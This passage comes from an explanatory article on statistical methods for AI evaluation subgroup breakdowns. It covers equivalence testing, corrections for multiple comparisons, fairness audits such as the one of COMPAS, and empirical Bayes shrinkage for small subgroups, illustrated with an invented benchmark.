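| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security, but the evidence for it was weaker because the researchers split race into five groups and food security into two. The age gap was never significant, but Roy and colleagues decline to call the models fair by age, since the audit could have missed a gap nearly three times as large.

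The researchers say that because their data are simulated, these numbers cannot be used to estimate disparities in real hospitals. The link between significance and the standardized gap is partly arithmetic, because a test statistic is a gap divided by its standard error. The stated minimum detectable difference was also too high in places. For disability it was 17 points, yet the 10-point gap was significant in all 16 diseases. Even so, an author who reports a gap should also report the smallest gap that the test could reliably have found.

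### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

The invented model scored 84% in biology and 82% in physics, and the p-value for this gap is 0.62. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −6 to +10 points, so the model could be 9 points better at biology. The high p-value therefore doesn't show that the model is equally good at both.

A claim of equality needs a different test. The author first states a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the whole interval for the gap lies inside it. This is an equivalence test. With a margin of 5 points either way, there are three possible results:

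- If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, the two accuracies are equivalent for practical purposes.
- If the whole interval lies beyond 5 points on one side, there is a difference large enough to matter.
- If the interval crosses either limit, the data are inconclusive.

The comparison between biology and physics is inconclusive. The comparison between law and biology is also inconclusive by this standard, because its interval of 4 to 20 points shows a difference, but that difference may not be more than 5 points.

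Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If the true accuracy were 82% in both subjects, a test would need about 1,240 questions per subject for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls inside the margin. Many analysts use a 90% interval instead, which is the usual choice for an equivalence test at the 5% level and lowers the number to about 1,010 per subject.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) applied this reasoning to their own company's product in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. The system reads medical records and recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or send the case to a person for review. They set a margin of 5 points in advance and compared the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases.

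| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 points |
| Ages 22–50 and over 50 | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 points |
| Lower and higher economic status | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to +2.8 points |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to +3.7 points |

None of the gaps was significant. The researchers claim equivalence for sex, age and economic status but call the result for race inconclusive. The interval for race barely fits within the equivalence margin, and it crosses the limit in all three analyses that adjust for one other characteristic and for the medical guideline (some guidelines are harder to apply than others). The test also had only a 51% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap. The researchers deserve credit for not reporting the lack of a significant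 racial gap as good news.

Their 5-point margin is generous, though, because when about 6% of decisions are wrong, it would allow one group an error rate of 11%, nearly twice the other's. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) discusses the same problem in drug trials and suggests setting the margin on a ratio, since a given change can be small relative to one effect and large relative to another. The intervals for sex and age would pass a much stricter margin, but the one for economic status would fail a margin of 2 points.

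Authors should fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterward they could choose one that the data satisfy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this when testing whether a model's behavior has changed. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to check that the method finds no change.

### When a test adds little

With very large subgroups, almost any gap is significant. If two subjects had 20,000 questions each and the model scored around 80%, a gap of 0.8 points would be significant. Two subjects hardly ever have exactly equal true accuracies, so the test only confirms what readers should already assume. Readers need the size of the gap and a margin to judge it by.

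A test is also unnecessary when the claim is only about the recorded answers, because the 12-point gap between law and biology in these 400 answers is exact. For a claim about benchmark accuracy, the relevant uncertainty is the variation between runs. The p-value of 0.004 applies to new law and biology questions, and an author who reports it should say so.

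## What changes when many subgroups are compared at once?

The p-value of 0.004 for law against biology is correct if the author picked that pair before seeing any scores. Most authors look at the whole table first, and a table with many subgroups allows many comparisons. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no true difference, so an author who makes enough comparisons will almost certainly find a "significant" difference by chance.

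Suppose a model is equally accurate in eight subjects and an author runs eight independent tests at the 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

| Subgroups | Chance of a false positive, one test per subgroup | Number of pairs | Expected false positives among all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 28 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 190 | 9.5 |
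| 57 | 95% | 1,596 | 80 |

Pairwise comparisons share subgroups, so their false positives tend to occur together. If one subgroup's score is unusually low by chance, several of its comparisons will come out significant. With eight subgroups of equal size, the chance of at least one false positive among the 28 pairs is about 50%, compared with 76% for 28 independent tests. The expected number of false positives is 1.4 in both cases.

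Comparing several models on several metrics multiplies the number of tests, as does dividing the data in more than one way. Eight subjects, five models and three metrics make 120 comparisons, and about six of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The number grows faster when groups of people combine several attributes. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a European audit that combines three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Testing each of the resulting 2,592 groups at the 5% level would give about 130 false positives if the model treated them all equally.

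The count of comparisons should also include those the author could easily have made instead. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a US survey, 52% of the babies of people rated "very attractive" were girls, against 44% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. The survey rated people on a five-point scale several times, so the researcher could have chosen a different cutoff or used another year's ratings. The paper counts 20 plausible comparisons, enough to produce one significant result on average by chance alone. An author who merges small subjects into "science" and "humanities" after seeing the scores has the same problem.

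### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning about comparing many subgroups comes from medicine. The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly saved lives. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of the *Lancet* wanted a table of results by type of patient, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line divided patients by star sign. The death counts for the first five weeks come from CTSU, the Oxford unit that coordinated the trial.

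| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seems to do nothing for Libras and Geminis. A test of whether the benefit differs between these two signs and the other ten gives a p-value of about 0.002. This is normally the right test for such a claim, but here the p-value is misleading because the researchers chose the two signs for their striking result. There are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, and 66 × 0.002 ≈ 0.13, so a difference this large for some pair of signs is not very surprising.

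Aspirin also appeared not to save lives among people with diabetes or an earlier heart attack. These results were easier to believe than the one for Geminis, though the differences between subgroups were only about as strong. The trial's researchers didn't believe them either. For example, aspirin had clearly reduced the number of new heart attacks among patients who had already had one.

Subgroups in AI breakdowns are usually more like diabetes than star signs, because an author can always find a plausible explanation for a difference. A low virology score could come from specialist vocabulary or from developers removing hazardous biology from the training data. If the astronomy score had been low instead, an author could have explained that just as easily.

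### Three corrections

In the invented breakdown, the natural set of tests compares each subject with the other seven combined. That gives eight p-values, and there are three common ways to correct them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with eight subjects, a subject counts as different only if its p-value is at most 0.05/8 = 0.00625. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives a short proof. Each subject with no true difference has at most a 0.05/8 chance of being counted as different. The chance that this happens to at least one of them can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 8 × 0.05/8 = 5%. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent.

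Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and sometimes finds more:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the subjects before it are significant.

The limits can rise without pushing the chance of a false positive above 5%. Suppose five of the eight subjects have no true difference. At most three other subjects can come before the first of these five, so its limit is at most 0.05/5. The chance that at least one of the five p-values is that small is at most 5 × 0.05/5 = 5%.

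The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1/8 × 0.05, the next with 2/8 × 0.05, and so on up to 8/8 × 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. That subject and all those before it are significant.

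If no subject truly differed, an average of about 8 × 0.023 ≈ 0.18 of the eight p-values would be as small as virology's 0.023. Declaring both law and virology different would therefore mean accepting about 0.18 false positives in two findings, or 9%, which is above the 5% allowed.

| Subject | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
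| Virology | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Biology | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Astronomy | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Physics | 0.47 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Economics | 0.53 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| History | 0.64 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Medicine | 0.75 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Only law remains significant, whichever correction the author uses. Virology is borderline. It would count as significant at a false discovery rate of 10%, but not with the p-value of about 0.04 from Fisher's exact test, which is safer for 30 questions.

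The procedures disagree more when many differences are real. Gelman and colleagues tested whether a programme for premature babies had worked at each of eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites without correction, six with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

### One test for all the subjects

A single test can check whether the model's true accuracy is the same in all eight subjects. It adds up how far each score lies from the overall accuracy p, giving more weight to subjects with more questions:

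χ² = Σ nₖ × (score of subject k − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

The total for the invented model is 17.3. If the model were equally accurate in every subject, the total would average 7, the number of subjects minus one (the "degrees of freedom"), and would be 17.3 or higher about 1.5% of the time. The p-value of 0.015 needs no correction for multiple comparisons because this is only one test.

The result is good evidence that the model's accuracy varies by subject, but it doesn't show which subjects differ. Law contributes 7.5 to the total and virology 5.0. The seven subjects other than law give 8.5 on 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.20), so their scores are compatible with equal accuracy.

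Some authors test each subject at the 5% level, without further correction, only if the overall test is significant. If the subjects are all equal, this keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, because the overall test is significant only 5% of the time. It fails if one subject really is different. A large true gap in law would make the overall test significant almost every time, and seven independent tests of the other subjects would then have a 30% chance of at least one false positive.

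### Comparing the best subject with the worst

Virology has the lowest score and astronomy the highest, and the p-value for the gap between them is about 0.02. But an author who picks out this pair because its gap is the largest has in effect searched all 28 pairs. If eight subjects of equal size had the same true accuracy, the gap between the best and worst scores would have a p-value this small about 30% of the time.

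None of the 28 pairwise differences is significant after a Bonferroni correction. The smallest p-value, 0.004 for law against biology, becomes 28 × 0.004 ≈ 0.11. Law still differs significantly from the other seven subjects combined, because comparing each subject with the rest takes only eight tests and compares law with 800 questions instead of 200.

Confidence intervals have the same weakness. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true accuracy for 5% of subjects, and these tend to be the subjects with extreme scores. If eight subjects had the same true accuracy, the interval for the lowest-scoring one would contain that accuracy only about 82% of the time. With 57 subjects, this would fall to about 24%.

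The simplest remedy is to widen every interval. If each of the eight intervals has 99.4% coverage (1 − 0.05/8), all eight contain their true accuracies at least 95% of the time, including whichever one the author decides to highlight. The Wilson interval for virology widens from 45.5–78.1% to about 39–82%.

This protects an author on average over all the subjects that might have come last. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, point out that some people need a stronger guarantee. Suppose a county tests a sample of pupils from each school to find one that is underperforming. The superintendent may be satisfied if the interval for the identified school is right 95% of the time, whichever school that is. The staff of one school will want it to be right in 95% of the cases where their school is identified.

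Hoff and Tokdar proved that any method that achieves such a guarantee for all possible true averages produces intervals with infinite average width, because the data contain very little information about the selected group when it only narrowly beat the next one. They instead propose approximate methods that use the other groups' results to estimate how strong the selection effect was. These are more reliable for the selected group than methods that are right only on average, but their intervals are wider.

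### Auditing many overlapping groups

School subjects usually divide the questions into separate sets, but groups of people overlap. A 22-year-old woman counts as a woman, as a person under 25 and as a woman under 25. A Bonferroni correction is still valid for such groups, but it is stricter than necessary because their results are positively correlated.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a method for this case. It uses the bootstrap to find a lower bound on how far each group's result lies above a target, such as the overall error rate:

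1. Redraw the test set at random, with repeats, and recalculate every group's gap from the target.
2. Record the largest amount by which any group's new gap exceeds its original one.
3. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that 95% of the recorded maximums stay below.
4. Use that value to set a margin for each group, and subtract the margin from the group's measured gap.

The bounds hold for all groups at once because the margins allow for the largest error in any group. Overlapping groups need no special treatment, because each redraw changes all the groups that share the same people.

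In the second step, results for very small groups vary so much that they would determine the maximum and make every group's margin huge. Cherian and Candès therefore give small groups less weight when they look for the maximum. In the simplest version, this makes the bounds for small groups too loose to use. A rescaled version fixes this for groups above a chosen size, 1% of the data in their experiments, but slightly loosens the bounds for the largest groups.

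Their guarantee applies to large samples. They simulated audits of 55 overlapping groups, using bounds that should all have held at once in 90% of audits. The rescaled bounds all held in 84% of audits with 100 observations and 88% of audits with 1,600. With 1,600 observations, the rescaled bounds also certified 74% of the groups that qualified, compared with 38% for the simple bounds.

Cherian and Candès use different standards for certifying that a model performs adequately for a group and for flagging a group as badly served. A false certificate could leave people exposed to a harmful model, so they limit the chance of issuing any. A false flag usually leads only to further checks, so they limit the false discovery rate instead, using a bootstrap p-value for each group and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They proved that this keeps the rate within the limit in large samples when the target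 is known in advance, provided that the groups don't overlap or the metric scores each prediction as right or wrong. On US census data, with a limit of 10%, the false discovery rate was below 5% at every sample size.

Cherian and Candès also audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. Earlier work had shown that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. They used records of 6,781 people to look for combinations of race, sex and age whose rate of this error was more than 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, so the problem affected young defendants in general, and among Black defendants it was concentrated in the young.

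### Newer auditing methods

The bootstrap is slow because it recalculates every group's result hundreds of times. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a method that avoids this resampling. To judge whether a group's true gap could be, say, 3 points, the method finds the smallest change to the weights of the test cases that would make the measured gap exactly 3 points. The more unequal the weights have to be, the less plausible a 3-point gap is. In large samples, the measure of how unequal they are follows a known distribution, which gives p-values and confidence regions.

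The simulations ran 2,000 audits in each of several settings, with 2,000 to 8,000 observations divided into 2, 5 or 10 groups. The new method's regions, which should have contained the true gaps 95% of the time, did so in 93.7% to 95.5% of audits, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. In the largest timing test, the bootstrap took 50 minutes, the new method 28 minutes and a simplified version about two seconds. The simplified version's coverage fell to about 91% with ten groups and 2,000 observations. The comparison used the simple bootstrap of Cherian and Candès and left out the rescaled one.

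The method's certificates are less convincing because the procedure certifies a model as fair when the test finds no significant gap, which treats "not significant" as "equal". Cherian and Candès instead require evidence that a group meets the standard.

Tang, Xie and Zhu, three of the same researchers, followed up with *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. It offers a strict test for formally declaring a violation and two screening tests for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse than making an unnecessary check.

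They simulated audits of 1,000 observations in 26 separate groups, about 38 per group, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. The observations had a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was a gap of 0.25. The table shows how often an audit raised at least one false alarm when every group was within the tolerance.

| True gap in every group | Strict test | Screening test | More sensitive screening test |
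|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 1% | 28% | 56% |
| 0.25 (the tolerance) | 5% | 27% | 90% |

The sensitive test finds more real problems but also raises more false flags. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by 0.25, it found 58% of them, while the strict test found 19%. On average, 16% of the sensitive test's flags were false, compared with 4% of the strict test's. The researchers acknowledge that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't extend to their screening tests. With only 100 simulated audits per setting, each figure in the table could be off by several points, but the pattern is clear. An auditor could reasonably use the sensitive test to decide where to collect more data, but should not publish its flags as findings.

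Whether a gap counts as a violation can depend as much on the tolerance as on the test. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, a larger share of Black than of white defendants went on to reoffend. Under the strict test, the gap was at least 2.5 points with 90% confidence, which counts as a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3.

### Should authors correct at all?

*Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001), a review of adjustment procedures, describes them as underused in biomedical research, and some researchers avoid them on principle.

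The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the classic case against correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that any correction that prevents false positives also hides some real differences. He also argued that researchers who correct treat chance as the default explanation for everything they observe, while scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. In Pawitan and Sjölander's summary of the argument, researchers should pursue every unusual finding and accept that some will mislead them.

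Frane replies that the Bonferroni correction doesn't assume that chance explains every difference. Its guarantee also holds when some differences are real, as the proof above shows. Another critic had likened correction to a doctor ordering 20 laboratory tests and learning only that some results are abnormal. Frane answers that this describes a single overall test, whereas with a Bonferroni correction each comparison is tested separately.

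Gelman and colleagues object for a different reason. They doubt that two true values are ever exactly equal, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the direction of a difference wrong or greatly exaggerating its size. They simulated eight schools with small true differences in how much a coaching course helped, and compared all 28 pairs in each of 1,000 simulations. Without correction, 7% of the comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction. At least one pair was significant in 47% of the simulations.

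They then analysed the same data with a joint model, which estimates all the schools together and pulls uncertain results towards the average. Only 0.5% of comparisons were significant, 89% of them in the right direction, and 5% of the simulations produced at least one significant comparison. The joint model was as cautious here as a correction would have been. But when they compared average mathematics scores across US states, where the true differences are large, it supported more confident claims than the corrected tests did.

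Gelman and colleagues agree with supporters of correction that a table of uncorrected comparisons is unreliable when true differences are small. They even accept a Bonferroni correction for the study of attractive parents, because real differences in the share of daughters are nearly always below one percentage point.

Hoff and Tokdar note that a joint model's intervals are right on average over all groups but can be wrong much more often for a group that is far from the others. This matters for audits because the subgroup an audit most needs to find may be such a group.

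In a safety or fairness audit, a missed harm may do more damage than a false alarm. That supports looser limits, such as a false discovery rate of 10% or the screening tests above, but it doesn't make uncorrected results reliable. False alarms can also lead developers to spend time fixing problems that don't exist, and after several of them developers may stop taking flags seriously. Pawitan and Sjölander recall that geneticists spent about two decades looking for links between single genes and diseases, and few of the links they reported held up. Geneticists now require a p-value below 0.00000005 when they scan the whole genome.

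### Subgroups named in advance

The most useful distinction is between subgroups that an author named before seeing the results and subgroups that the author found by searching them. Pawitan and Sjölander give the example of a cancer drug tested on ten measures of patients' health. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for a score of how well patients could function. Multiplying it by ten to correct for the ten comparisons gives 0.07, which is not significant. If the researchers had declared that score their main interest beforehand, the 0.007 would have needed no correction.

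Under this rule, another team that cared only about that score could correctly report a significant result from the same data. Pawitan and Sjölander conclude that no formula can determine which tests belong together. Counting all the tests in one paper, for instance, would reward authors for splitting their results over several papers.

Evidence for Action, a US programme that funds research on health equity, argues that when theory or earlier evidence predicts a difference for a small group, researchers should often test it directly, without an overall test or a correction for multiple comparisons. *Gender Shades* fits this description because it set out to examine darker-skinned women.

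For the invented model, a virology laboratory that planned from the start to check virology can report the unadjusted p-value of 0.023, or 0.04 with the exact test. An author who chose virology after seeing it at the bottom of the table can't, and would do better to write new questions. If the true gap is as large as the measured 17 points, about 60 new virology questions would give an 80% chance of confirming it. If the gap is only 10 points, which is quite possible for a subject that stood out because of its low score, the same chance would require about 165.

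## What can be reported about subgroups too small to measure alone?

Testing the invented model on more virology questions is the surest way to find out whether it is weak in that subject, but authors can't always get more questions. A disease may be rare, a dialect may have few speakers, and questions that only a specialist can write are expensive. An author who has to publish with 30 virology questions can still report the results in several very different ways.

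| Choice | What readers learn about virology | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the subject out | Nothing | A real failure stays invisible |
| Merge it with astronomy as "other" | "Other" scores 77.1% (54 of 70) | The figure describes neither subject |
| Print the score with a warning | 63.3%, with an interval from 45.5% to 78.1% | The interval is too wide to act on, and readers may remember only the 63.3% |
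| Estimate it with help from the other subjects | About 74.3% | The estimate misleads if virology is unlike the others |
| Write more questions | A narrower interval | Time and money |

### Leaving out and merging

If the author left out every subject with fewer than 50 questions, the gap between the model's best and worst scores would fall from 24 points to 12. Part of that fall would be an improvement, because chance produced some of the 24 points. But the gap would shrink just as much if the model really were bad at virology, and readers couldn't tell whether it was.

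Merging small subgroups keeps their answers in the table but can hide as much as leaving them out. Astronomy has the highest score of the eight subjects and virology the lowest, but their combined score looks ordinary. Merging virology into biology would give 81.3%, which hides virology's low score. Merging is safe only if the subgroups have similar true accuracies, and small subgroups have too few answers to establish that.

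Authors often face this choice when they combine attributes. The diabetes data that Herlihy and colleagues used has 5,000 patients, an average of 156 for each of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and race. But the patients are spread unevenly. Eight combinations have fewer than 10 patients, and a minimum of 25 would remove nearly half of the combinations, even though one of the four race categories is already "other".

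A model could be right about all six Hispanic women over 80 and still have a true accuracy of 61% for that group, the lower end of the Wilson interval. Some measures, such as the false negative rate (the share of patients returning to hospital within a month whom the model missed), can't be calculated at all for a subgroup in which nobody returned.

Himmelreich and colleagues note that each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups. Ten attributes would divide the 5,000 patients into 1,024 subgroups, averaging fewer than five patients each. They add that disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, so a group that is small in a test set may be large in the population.

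An author can avoid these losses by printing the small subgroup's score with its interval. Other researchers can then add its 19 right answers out of 30 to their own counts, which they can't do if the author drops or merges the row. The drawback is that extreme scores attract attention, and small subgroups produce most of them.

### Combining a subject's score with the average

Statisticians have long made estimates for small groups by combining each group's own data with data from other groups. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot used this approach to estimate incomes in small places from US census data.

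The simplest version uses two estimates of the model's true accuracy in virology. One is the virology score, which varies around the true accuracy with variance σ², the square of its standard error. The other is the overall accuracy of 79.8%. If the subjects' true accuracies vary around the overall accuracy with variance A, the between-subgroup variance, then the squared error of this second estimate is A on average.

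A weighted average puts weight w on the subject's own score and 1 − w on the overall accuracy. If the two errors are independent, its expected squared error is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²A.

The error is smallest where its slope, 2wσ² − 2(1 − w)A, is zero. Solving for w gives

w = A / (A + σ²).

Statisticians call this an empirical Bayes estimate. It is Bayesian because it starts from an assumption about how true accuracies are distributed, and empirical because the analyst estimates that distribution from the same data. Shrinkage is the general name for moving scores towards a common value.

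For the invented model, A is 0.00385, the variance left in the observed scores after subtracting the noise. Virology's σ² is 0.0077, so its own score gets a weight of 0.00385 / (0.00385 + 0.0077) ≈ 0.33. The shrunken estimate is 0.33 × 63.3 + 0.67 × 79.8 ≈ 74.3%.

| Subject | Items | Score | Weight on own score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 84.0% | 0.85 | 83.4% |
| History | 200 | 81.0% | 0.83 | 80.8% |
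| Law | 200 | 72.0% | 0.79 | 73.6% |
| Physics | 150 | 82.0% | 0.80 | 81.6% |
| Medicine | 100 | 81.0% | 0.71 | 80.7% |
| Economics | 80 | 82.5% | 0.68 | 81.6% |
| Astronomy | 40 | 87.5% | 0.58 | 84.3% |
| Virology | 30 | 63.3% | 0.33 | 74.3% |

Law now has the lowest estimated accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that only law's difference remains significant after correction for multiple tests. If the assumptions hold, the typical error for virology falls from 8.8 points to 5.1, compared with 6.2 points from using the overall accuracy alone.

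The new order at the bottom of the table could easily be wrong. Under the same assumptions, there is still about a 45% chance that the model's true accuracy is lower in virology than in law. The earlier Bayesian comparison gave a chance of about 85% because it started from a different assumption.

The order also depends on how the analyst estimates the noise. Herlihy and colleagues assume the variance of a single item is the same in every subgroup and estimate it from all items together. With that method and the same A, the estimates become 72.9% for virology and 73.3% for law, so virology is last again.

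Using the pooled variance is safer for strong models. If the invented model had a perfect score in astronomy, the usual formula would give a σ² of zero and leave the estimate at 100%. The pooled variance would give the score a weight of about a half and lower the estimate to about 90%.

### How much to shrink

The virology estimate depends heavily on A. The square root of A is estimated at 6.2 points, with an interval from about zero to 14. If the square root were zero, the virology estimate would be 79.8%, the same as for every other subject. If it were 14 points, the estimate would be 68.0%. If A were estimated from the other seven subjects, which vary much less, the virology estimate would be 78.1%.

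The analyst also has to decide which subgroups to combine. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines information only within related areas, so results in one programming language affect the estimate for another, but results in law do not. Under that rule, the virology estimate might move towards the combined score for biology and medicine, which is 83%. With the same weight, it would be 76.5%.

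These researchers also repeat the analysis over a range of starting assumptions and report the lowest and highest results. An author could do the same for virology and report "between 68% and 80%, depending on how much subjects are assumed to differ". This is less satisfying than 74.3%, but it shows readers that the estimate depends on that assumption.

Another approach is to use the data to choose among candidate shrinkage models, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) develops a method for doing so. In the paper's tests, the method's choices agreed with those based on a separate validation sample, and it estimated the chosen model's error much more accurately.

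### Tests on real benchmarks

The best evidence that shrinkage helps comes from experiments in which researchers hide most of a large dataset and estimate its subgroup accuracies from the small sample that remains. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) did this with 12 multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and the commonsense test HellaSwag. When a dataset wasn't already divided into subjects or topics, they grouped questions with similar wording.

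They drew a sample from each dataset in proportion to the subgroups' sizes, with at least 10 questions from the smallest subgroup that had 50 or more to draw from. They then estimated each subgroup's accuracy in three ways and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full dataset, repeating the process 1,000 times:

- The direct estimate is the subgroup's own score.
- The regression estimate predicts the score from other information, such as the wording of the questions, the model's confidence and which model is answering.
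- The empirical Bayes estimate is a weighted average of the two, with the same weights as above. The regression estimate takes the place of the overall accuracy.

On average, the empirical Bayes estimate's mean squared error was about 30% lower than the direct estimate's and about 20% lower than the regression's. Because the squared error of a direct estimate is inversely proportional to the number of questions, a 30% reduction is about the same as the reduction from adding 43% more questions to every subgroup.

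The gain came from switching between the two simpler estimates as needed. The regression was usually better for subgroups with 15 questions or fewer, and the direct estimate for larger ones. In a further experiment, Fogliato and colleagues gave every subgroup the same number of questions. With 10 questions each, the median error was 81% of the direct estimate's for empirical Bayes and 90% for the regression alone. With 50 questions each, the figures were 86% and 152%.

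Empirical Bayes had 1.6 times the error of the direct estimate on the parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, where models write out their answers. This was because most subgroups there were already large. On two smaller datasets about people, the regression did better than empirical Bayes. Both datasets had fewer than ten subgroups, which the researchers suggest is too few to estimate A well. The invented breakdown has the same problem, with eight subgroups.

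The language models in the study were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, and are now old. Their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the study tests a method of estimating accuracy that doesn't depend on which model answered the questions. Current models probably get perfect scores more often, which would make the pooled variance more important.

The empirical Bayes intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones. They were meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time, and on most datasets they did so at least 90% of the time. This coverage is averaged over all subgroups, so, as with the joint model discussed earlier, it can be lower for unusual ones. Fogliato and colleagues warn that analysts who overlook this may draw unsupported conclusions from tests on single subgroups. They also say that an analyst who cares about only some subgroups shouldn't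 choose the method with the lowest average error over all of them.

### Using attributes that subgroups share

Pulling every subgroup's estimate towards one average ignores what the subgroups have in common. Hispanic women over 80, for example, share an age band, a sex or an ethnicity with other patients. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues uses these shared characteristics.

It describes each of the 32 subgroups with 42 yes-or-no features, one for each subgroup and one for each sex, age band and race. It adds seven features about the patients, such as how often they had been in hospital in the past year. The regression predicts each subgroup's result as a constant plus the effects of its features, and it gives more weight to larger subgroups.

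The lasso, a penalty on the total size of the effects, keeps an effect only if it improves the predictions enough. The regression would return the raw scores without the penalty and would give every subgroup the same result if the penalty were very heavy. The researchers chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the data and checking which penalty predicted it best.

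To test the method, they treated nearly 74,000 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them. They estimated six performance measures for a model that predicts which patients will return within a month. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the older James-Stein shrinkage estimator all had much lower errors than the raw scores, and the improvement was greatest in subgroups with 25 patients or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best for these small subgroups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better for the large ones.

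The regression's intervals had close to the intended coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

Shrinkage didn't help with every measure. For the false negative rate, the intervals remained wide and a test detected no variation between subgroups. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that there was too little data to tell whether the model served every subgroup equally well.

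### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model applies the same idea to several levels at once, such as questions within subjects, subjects within wider areas, and areas within a model's overall ability. Analysts at the UK AI Security Institute built a software package for this, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) recommends it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Such small tests are becoming more common because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

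They demonstrate the package on three examples. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging all the answers would give a result close to the reasoning score, but the hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two scores. In another, four models each attempted 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. A model usually passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten, so the researchers gave each task its own probability of success, which fitted the data better.

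These examples illustrate the method but, unlike the experiments of Fogliato and of Herlihy, don't compare its estimates with known true accuracies. Luettgau and colleagues show that their intervals are wider than conventional error bars, but they compare 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error, which would be narrower under any method.

Two of their choices need care with small subgroups. The model for the coding and reasoning example starts by assuming that the areas' true accuracies are very similar. For accuracies near 80%, this means a standard deviation across areas of at most about 3 points. With thousands of questions, the data easily outweigh this assumption, as the 37-point gap shows. With 30 questions, the assumption would pull the estimate for virology most of the way to the average.

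Another proposed rule treats two accuracies as equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other. The Wilson interval for virology contains the whole interval for law, so the two subjects would count as equivalent only because virology has so few questions. An equivalence test with a margin set in advance avoids this mistake.

### Can shrinkage hide a badly served group?

Shrinkage makes subgroup estimates more accurate on average but makes some of them worse. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed tests of five commercial speech recognition systems on recordings of 105 speakers. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest. The structured regression moved both groups' estimates towards the middle, and moved them further when the analysis counted each speaker once. If the original error rates are right, the shrunken figures understate the harm to Black men.

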